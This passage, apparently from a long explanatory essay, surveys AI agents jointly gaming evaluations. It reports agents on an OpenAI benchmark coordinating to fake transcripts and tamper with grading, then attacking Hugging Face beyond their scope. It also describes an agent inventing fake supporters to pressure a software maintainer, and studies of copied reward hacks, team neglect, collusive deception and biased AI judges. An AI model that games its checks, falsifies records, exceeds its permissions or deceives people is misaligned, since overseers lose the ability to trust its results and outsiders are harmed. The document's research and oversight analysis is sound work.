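In Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to decide whether to trust that solution while they were rapidly losing the ability to follow the work behind it.

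## Have AI systems worked together to fool an evaluation?

AI agents have already worked together to try to fool one of their developer's tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to work separately found one another on a shared message board, and many of them spent days looking for a way to get passing scores on tasks they hadn't done as instructed. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

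These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over six days at OpenAI, they studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

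OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), these were 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the start as 26 June, but almost all their evidence dates from 7 July onwards. Agents had been using similar message boards in training since May, and after 13 July they compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. The independent findings about the agents' goals therefore cover only the middle of this period.

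### Tasks that could not be solved

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, which it submits as proof. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the data any other way. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the weakness provided. They included these programs unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable.

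OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The scoring gave an agent with an impossible task no reason to admit that it was stuck. The agents expected to fail if they were caught cheating, but they would also fail if they reported honestly. If an agent thought it had even a 1% chance of fooling the scorer, its expected score was 0.01 for cheating and zero for honesty.

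OpenAI says a key driver of the agents' behaviour was that they had no safe way to give up. It also found that agents were more likely to end up on the board when allowed to reason for longer. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched took part, though many of the others may never have come across the board.

### A check that OpenAI never ran

According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report, within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. They could have passed by submitting that answer, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they got it. But some agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended weakness.

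They therefore set out to make cheating look like honest work. They tried to replace the programs with versions that could be attacked as instructed, to falsify the records of their actions, and to interfere with the grading. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these projects accounted for most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began. Agents that had already seen the answer to their task described themselves as "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to detect where the answer first appeared in their transcripts. Some warned newcomers not to look at it.

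OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame", because the agents were reasoning about how to satisfy a scorer that worked differently from how they imagined. Their efforts could not have improved their scores, but they reveal more about the agents than a successful cheat would have, because the agents were acting on a belief about what the scorer would look for. That belief gave them a reason to fake evidence of using the intended method instead of actually using it, which is a difficulty for proposals to score how AI systems do their work.

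The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for recruitment and had their reasoning classified by motive. An agent could have several motives: 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them but hoped to find something useful.

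OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, saying that the agents tried to cheat by finding them online. Cotra also assumed before the investigation that the agents wanted to steal answers, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) explains that most of the attackers were looking for better ways to undermine the scorer. A stolen answer would help an agent with one task, whereas a reliable way to fool the scorer could have helped all the agents.

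### Risking a score for the group

OpenAI scored each agent separately, so agents could free ride, like the partners in Holmström's problem. A general way to fool the scorer would help all of them, so each agent would do best to leave the risky experiments to others. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents doing this. Agents shared their findings freely, and some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, even though only other agents could use the results.

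One agent became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and it had other agents recruit volunteers that were close to the end of their allotted work. Some recruiters applied pressure. One told a reluctant agent that it was already poisoned, so it had nothing to lose, and that its experiment would save hundreds of others. Another agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," and eventually agreed to end its run early, though it still had much of its allotted work left.

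A poisoned agent might have considered this a small sacrifice. If it estimated its chance of passing at 2%, it would give up only 0.02 points on average. But an agent that cared only about its own score would still have kept that chance, since it would have finished before anyone could use the results to help it. The volunteers' behaviour is therefore evidence against the simplest picture, in which a system always maximises its own reward. Other agents were more careful about their scores. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment called off its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it thought the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

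Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit exchanges of favours, so the arrangements in Tirole's theory explain little of this cooperation. A shared habit explains it better, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and an agent might have taken a request on the board for a legitimate instruction. The investigators didn't examine how training had affected the agents' willingness to cooperate.

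Agents on the board could change what others were trying to do. OpenAI describes an agent that objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its assigned scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents sometimes coordinated poorly, overwriting each other's work or ignoring requests to wait.

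The incident is strong evidence that many AI systems can cooperate to produce a false result without a shared score or payment, so the incentives described earlier don't fully explain their cooperation. Each agent had a reason to want a way to cheat, but its own score gave it no reason to sacrifice itself for the others.

### Deceiving the scorer but not people

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and some looser estimates were around 50%. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of these alterations were small, obvious tests. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different records, but the investigators found altered entries in transcripts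 that OpenAI gave them.

Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain why it wanted to alter its transcript, it was trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, where they discussed their plans openly. They often thought about how to get past automated security checks, but only rarely about hiding from people. In the clearest examples of deceiving people, the agents deceived outsiders, such as by writing harmless-sounding descriptions for malicious contributions to Hugging Face.

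This finding limits what the incident can show about AI systems misleading their overseers together. If the agents had fooled the scorer, OpenAI's staff would have had a false picture of the models' abilities, although a sudden run of passes on tasks no model had ever solved might have made them suspicious. But misleading the staff would have been a side effect. The agents' stated reasoning gives almost no evidence that they were cooperating in order to mislead people.

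It is still the kind of deception one would expect from systems trained on outcomes, because such training favours whatever satisfies the scorer, which for many of these models' tasks was a program. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have ignored their written reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train on it, so they may have learned that scorers don't check it. Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead people when the reward approximated human judgement, so agents like these would plausibly target people if people scored them, but the incident doesn't test that.

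Cotra is more worried. The techniques for fooling the scorer affected the same transcripts that human investigators might read, and Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden their actions better if they had been trying to fool people. To Cotra, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. This judgement assumes that future agents will become more ambitious and deceptive. The agents' ability to organise supports the concern, but their stated aims were mostly about passing a test.

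The evidence about the agents' aims is also incomplete. An agent's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour, and successful concealment would be hard to detect. The investigators relied on AI models to read most of the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out a few stronger attempts to deceive people.

### Nobody raised the alarm

None of the agents in the transcripts alerted a person. A search found only three to six that considered it, or fewer than one in 200. Some thought reporting wasn't their task or didn't see an easy way to do it. Others took their concerns to the message board instead, treating the other agents as a suitable authority.

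OpenAI found that some agents refused to take part. One looked at what the others were doing to Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Agents could also restrain each other. When one suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first dropped it. But an agent that refuses to take part without reporting what it saw doesn't help the overseer learn what happened.

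Christiano expected other AI systems to oppose or report a single bad one, but these agents rarely did either. Nobody had appointed them as auditors or rewarded them for reporting, so the incident doesn't show how auditors would behave. But it does show that an overseer shouldn't expect a warning just because many agents know about a problem and some object to it.

The agents could keep going without deceiving OpenAI's staff. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and noticed another message board, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI says that the people leading its response in early July did not realise how significant the communication was. The company uncovered the attack on Hugging Face only after an alert on 19 July.

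### What training had rewarded

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt each other's goals. The incident took place during an evaluation, so OpenAI looked for the origins of these patterns in the models' earlier training, where it found the rewards for unintended methods mentioned above.

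In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not inspect. It found a way to reach the original and, after considering whether this was allowed, copied it into its answer. The copy earned a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In another task, the agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself powers that OpenAI hadn't intended it to have, changed the time, and was rewarded.

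OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly looked for ways around the limits of their environment. In rare cases, agents that were supposed to work alone also communicated with each other. In May, for example, one left a note asking others for a file it needed. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant over the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data an agent wasn't meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that the agents began communicating because they generalised from training that allowed them to cooperate, and that later rewards reinforced the behaviour.

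These findings strengthen the evidence linking flawed scores to bad behaviour, because the rewards came from a developer's ordinary training and not from an experiment designed to produce cheating. They also suggest a partial answer to Turner's doubts about large, unfamiliar schemes, because during training these models had already tried to get around limits and contact other agents, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. The attack could have combined these habits on a larger scale without any long-standing plan.

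However, a behaviour can become more common during training for other reasons, such as models becoming more capable and so finding more ways around their limits. A comparison with a similar model trained without the flawed rewards would give better evidence of the cause. OpenAI claims only that the rewards for probing the environment "may have contributed" to what happened in the evaluation, and the independent investigation didn't cover the models' training.

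The two training examples also involved forbidden methods more than false results. The copied software was the required software, and the post did show the required time. Scoring that doesn't detect such shortcuts rewards cheating, but an agent can earn the reward without misleading anyone. OpenAI separately found that models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator, which is closer to the behaviour that Christiano's argument predicts.

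### An invented supporter

In a second incident that month, an agent did try to deceive a person who was reviewing its work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks by asking seven models to solve security challenges on them. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous activity. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

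Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these unsanctioned actions, across nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The 19 actions were not independent, since most came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Changes to such a project must be approved by a maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looks after it. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, describes a second account that posed as another person endorsing the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The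 maintainer refused to approve the code.

A false supporter can be persuasive because people treat a second opinion as independent evidence. Suppose a maintainer thinks a proposed change has a 50% chance of being safe. If genuine users endorse 60% of safe changes and 10% of unsafe ones, an endorsement should raise that chance to about 86%. But if the change's author also controls the supporter's account and will always endorse the change, the endorsement adds no information and the chance should stay at 50%. The auditors that were copies of one another had the same problem.

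Christiano used this case as an example in his Toronto lecture. Field reports that the agent created "a second agent" to support it, but AISI describes a single agent using fake identities. Two agents would have made this a clear case of AI systems jointly deceiving a person, but there was only one. The case shows that a current model can fake agreement between people, but not that separate systems would support each other's false reports.

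The maintainer was also a stranger whose approval the agent sought, not its overseer. AISI had set the task and was running the evaluation. AISI concludes that the agent deceived people as a by-product of pursuing its task, and that nobody had instructed it to deceive them. This is good evidence that a model may mislead a human reviewer who stands in the way of its task. It doesn't show whether the agent learned to do this from rewards for good-looking results.

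AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI also hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people. But these mistakes don't fully explain the behavior, since it sometimes occurred even when agents had the instructions they needed. AISI found no evidence that the behavior caused real-world harm.

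It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and AISI describes the evidence as mixed. Anthropic examined a separate incident in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Its actions were consistent with knowing that the situation was real. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model still took offensive actions. This makes a mistaken belief in a simulation a less convincing excuse for Mythos 5 in general, but it doesn't establish what the agent in AISI's test believed.

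In another part of the AISI incident, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found and used these. An agent could therefore help others after its own run had ended, and a later agent might take over a false identity that already had a convincing history. But AISI attributes the pressure on the maintainer to a single agent, so this cooperation is not evidence that the agents deceived the maintainer together.

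## What do experiments show about AI systems that work with or judge one another?

An incident shows only what a group of AI agents did, while an experiment can also show what the same agents do alone. Researchers can run one model by itself and in a group, changing one condition at a time. They have found several ways a group can mislead people. Agents may copy each other's cheating (imitation), make the same mistakes (shared error), leave a problem for others to deal with (neglect), or support each other's lies (joint deception). The evidence is good for the first three but much more limited for joint deception.

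### Copying a teammate's cheat

The largest set of experiments concerns imitation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. Vaid told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer whenever the faulty test ran.

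Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted. The record marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated.

The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions, not from being in a team. This sentence explained that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Single agents who read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who had an empty record and didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68. Telling agents that only the visible result counted was therefore enough to make many of them cheat, even though their instructions still included the rule against it.

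Seeing a cheat succeed had a larger effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The label might have acted as permission, or the code might have shown agents a method that worked. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents identical code with different labels. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share who copied it fell from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore mattered, but most agents used the method without it.

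In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. An overseer who catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may help cheating spread.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and the record did not show whether the system had accepted any code. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread therefore depended heavily on the task, and differences between tasks may explain part of the gap between 44% and 2%.

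Honest agents could slow the spread by warning others about the faulty test, especially if the system hadn't already accepted the cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents copied the cheat when it wasn't labelled as accepted, compared with 82% when it was.

The effect was weaker when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Fresh agents cheated 39% of the time, compared with 70% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and went on to a new problem in the same conversation, and 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

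Agents can imitate one another without agreeing on anything or wanting to mislead anyone. But an overseer who read the record would see one accepted program after another and might take this as strong evidence that the agents had solved the problem. Imitation could also help explain why so many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July.

### Problems that nobody owns

People often do less about a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in AI agents. They gave a job either to one agent or to a team of nine agents, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

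In one job, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, more than the total budget of $100,000.

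When a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents wrote a program to detect sepsis, the share of cases it caught was about 59 percentage points lower than when a single agent wrote it. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. More capable models did not have larger gaps on both tasks tested. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't rely on tests of a single agent, or of a team on a different task, to predict how a team will behave.

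Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs to find out what had gone wrong. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

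Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned tasks and neglect harm that they saw, even though they would have tried to prevent it if working alone. Each programmer could truthfully report that its own part was finished, while the complete program sent patients with sepsis home. An overseer who read only those reports would get a false picture.

Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. A group chat helped in some cases but not others. The most reliable change was to have the project manager write a safety document before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. This brought the sepsis results back into the range of single agents. A similar arrangement also worked for teams writing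 consulting proposals with Opus 4.1. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

*Worse Together* (2026) reports a similar problem among agents working for different people. Each agent had to run jobs for its own user from a shared budget that was too small to cover all the jobs. With eight or sixteen users, teams did worse than a single agent that handled all the users' requests. Adding a leader that ranked the jobs by value helped in all but the largest teams, which suggests that no agent had been managing the budget as a whole.

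Agents can also come to neglect a required check together. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that had to approve or reject each other's work. Under the rules, an agent could approve work only after seeing its partner's complete log, but the logs were at least ten times too long to fit in the messages the agents could send. An agent that followed the rule would therefore reject everything. But approving usually earned a higher reward, because the reward depended on whether the verdict was correct.

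After the pairs of agents began approving each other's work, Cahyono told them the rewards had stopped. They kept approving it in 56%, 97% or 100% of episodes, depending on the model. Wiping both agents' memories ended the practice completely. An overseer who removes an incentive therefore can't assume the behaviour will stop, at least while the agents remember what they did before.

This behavior, which Cahyono calls collusion, is closer to neglect than to joint deception, because the agents had dropped a check that they couldn't carry out. When Cahyono let them send complete logs and planted faulty work, they approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Before that change, though, an overseer who saw two approvals would have been wrong to think that either agent had read the other's log.

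### Teams that lie to their manager

The clearest experiment on joint deception involves insider trading. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a simulated investment portfolio and a secret tip about a merger. In some runs, a single agent decided whether to trade and reported its reasons to a manager. In others, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the decision and wrote the report. If the report hid the tip, the manager asked directly whether the system had known about the merger.

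The researchers did not tell the agents to use the tip or to hide it, but they varied how much pressure the agents faced and whether the instructions emphasised ethics or profit. Across seven models, single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams did so in 68.2%. Single agents kept up a false explanation when questioned in 31.0% of runs, and teams did so in 62.2%.

In these figures, teams deceived about twice as often as single agents, mainly because they were much more likely to make an improper trade. Among runs with such a trade, the deception lasted through questioning in about 88% for single agents and 91% for teams, so working together made agents only slightly more likely to hide a trade once they had made it.

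Onyame and colleagues found shared cover stories in the teams' messages, which is evidence that agents deceived together and not just that one agent lied for an innocent team. However, the agents were playing roles in a scenario designed to tempt them, and the models were older and less capable than current ones. The researchers also found the behaviour easy to reduce. When agents had ethical instructions but faced a threat to their organisation, training on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, cut persistent deception by teams from 80% to 3%.

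### Judges with the same blind spots

An AI judge that misses the same flaws as the model it is checking, like the earlier auditors that were copies of one another, will approve a false report that overlooks those flaws. It can do this without lying, neglecting its job or copying anyone's answer.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share mistakes. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that would occur by chance. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the questions. If they instead agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also covers questions with more options and accounts for how confident each model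 is.

They then had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were correct, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

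Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, had more errors in common. Both studies used models that are now old. Goel and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and didn't show that similarity causes the higher scores.

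A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how much this matters when one model checks another. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes. The share of false claims that both accept is:

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%.

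Using models from different developers helps only modestly. By one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of false claims that both models accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate from 20% to 15% would reduce it more, to 6.8%, with the correlation still at 0.36. In the study's data, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and pairs from different families 8.9%. By another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

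When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. The share would be lower in work with fewer false claims. But the models judged fixed statements, and their mistakes may be more closely related when one judges what the other has written.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

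### Models that favour their own work

A model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so high ratings alone don't show bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) therefore compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written which. If the other seven judges ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, that model's bias was two places.

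All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. Even the two models whose answers the panel ranked lowest placed their own work higher than the others did. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't establish which rankings were medically right.

Revealing the authors' names slightly reduced the bias, which is hard to explain if models were deliberately promoting themselves. They may prefer a style or a kind of evidence that they also tend to use. But they may also recognise their own writing when it is unlabelled. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own work more when they correctly identified it as theirs. Either way, the evidence suggests shared error rather than an agreement between copies.

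Models can also become more lenient when they judge their own recent actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions both in a new conversation and in one where the model had apparently taken the action earlier. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code in the second case. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the question followed its own action.

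Simply telling a model that it had written something didn't have this effect. The bias was strongest when the model really had produced the action. Developers often test AI monitors on fixed examples from other sources, so they may overestimate how well a monitor will check its own work. Khullar and colleagues think this bias probably has different causes from deliberate collusion, but both can lead a monitor not to report a bad action.

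### Using AI to investigate AI

These weaknesses affected the independent investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, although some of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it.

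Wijk and colleagues found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. For example, its account of one agent's disguised attack on a private Hugging Face project didn't make clear that the attack was malicious and deceptive. They warned that their report might therefore be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception. The model also made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart.

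The example is consistent with shared error, but the model might adopt the viewpoint of any agent it reads about, related or not. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the model lying. But they couldn't rule out joint deception, because the model had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the researchers weren't confident they would have caught such deception.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which models deliberately mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so these cases show that a model can falsify a review, but they don't measure how often models would do so.

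A later benchmark, introduced in *How good are slop-vestigators?*, compared different models as investigators. It was based on another message board, which OpenAI agents had set up on a German wiki. People had already investigated the board, and the researchers took 38 findings from their report. Twelve models then received the logs and had up to two hours to write their own reports. Their scores depended mostly on how many of the findings they covered, and partly on how well their summaries conveyed the story. Even the best models missed much of what people had found. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, at 51.5%, though a weaker Claude model took over in some runs after Opus 5 refused to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol came next, at 48.6%.

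OpenAI's models were much less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from an AI company. To test whether they were protecting OpenAI, the researchers replaced its name with Anthropic's throughout the logs and changed "GPT" to "Claude". On average, OpenAI's models were about as unlikely to suggest this after the change, which is evidence that they weren't protecting OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested it more often after the change, in 24% of cases instead of 15%, but the researchers found no statistically significant bias in favour of a particular company.

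OpenAI's models may share a blind spot, or may need more evidence before making such a claim. The researchers put the chance that the models were covering for other AI systems at about 5%. One reader suggested that a model might recognise its own writing style even after the names had changed, but the researchers thought this fairly unlikely. They had considered testing it by having another model reword the agents' messages, but decided the experiment would be expensive and hard to do well.

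## Would more sensors, AI auditors or rival AI systems keep reports honest?

An overseer who scores AI systems by results can try to make those results harder to fake by measuring more, using auditors who gain nothing from a false report, or rewarding one AI system for exposing another. The best evidence that such changes can work comes from a trial with human pollution auditors in India. Engineers in that trial could check an auditor's report by repeating the measurements, but people overseeing AI systems often have no check that good.

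### Adding cameras

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted pictures, and the system carries out a sequence that leads to pictures they like. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief replace the diamond with a fake. People would give both sequences the same score because the camera would show the same picture.

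Adding cameras makes plans that fool them without protecting the diamond rarer. If one plan in 1,000 protects the diamond and one in 10,000 only fools the camera, a system that picks at random among the plans that look good has about a 9% chance of picking a fake. If people add cameras until only one plan in 10 million fools them all, that chance falls to about 0.01%. But the chance also depends on how hard it is to protect the diamond. Against a much cleverer thief, perhaps only one plan in a billion would work. About 99% of the good-looking plans would then be fakes, even with the extra cameras. The OpenAI agents with unsolvable tasks faced an extreme version of this problem, since no permitted method could have earned them a pass.

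Christiano and colleagues think people should set up many independent sensors but not rely on them, because the sensors might stop being enough once plans become sufficiently sophisticated. They also think it is dangerous for people to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI system.

Hidden cameras would help for a while, because a system trained without them is unlikely to have learned to fool them. They help less if the system can work out where people would put them, or if its later training includes their recordings.

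### Asking the system what happened

A predictor must somehow take tampering into account to predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it. In that sense, it has information that people watching the video don't. If people could get a truthful answer from it to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked. Researchers call the problem of getting such answers eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

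The obvious approach is to add a part that answers questions, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it stays truthful in harder ones. But two very different reporters could do perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" puts into words what the predictor represents as having happened. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and answers with that.

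| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score, but the human simulator scores higher when people make mistakes. For example, if they mislabel 2% of the cases in a predictable way, the simulator can match every label, while the translator matches only 98%. The simulator is useless where people need help, because it repeats the conclusion they would have reached anyway. If people relied on the simulator, the system guarding the diamond would still score well by fooling them.

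Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. If a system can learn to predict the mistakes the evaluator makes in training, any system that gets the best possible score in every situation must be dishonest. The risk of dishonesty remains if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training that is based only on behaviour and doesn't favour any of several equally capable systems may then produce one that simulates the evaluator.

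The second result doesn't show how likely this is. In practice, training favors some systems over others that behave the same way, because they are easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since it could reuse what the predictor had already worked out about the situation. But simulating a person might be easier to learn, and the theorem doesn't establish which is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If a system used concepts that people lack, it might be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

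### Looking inside the system

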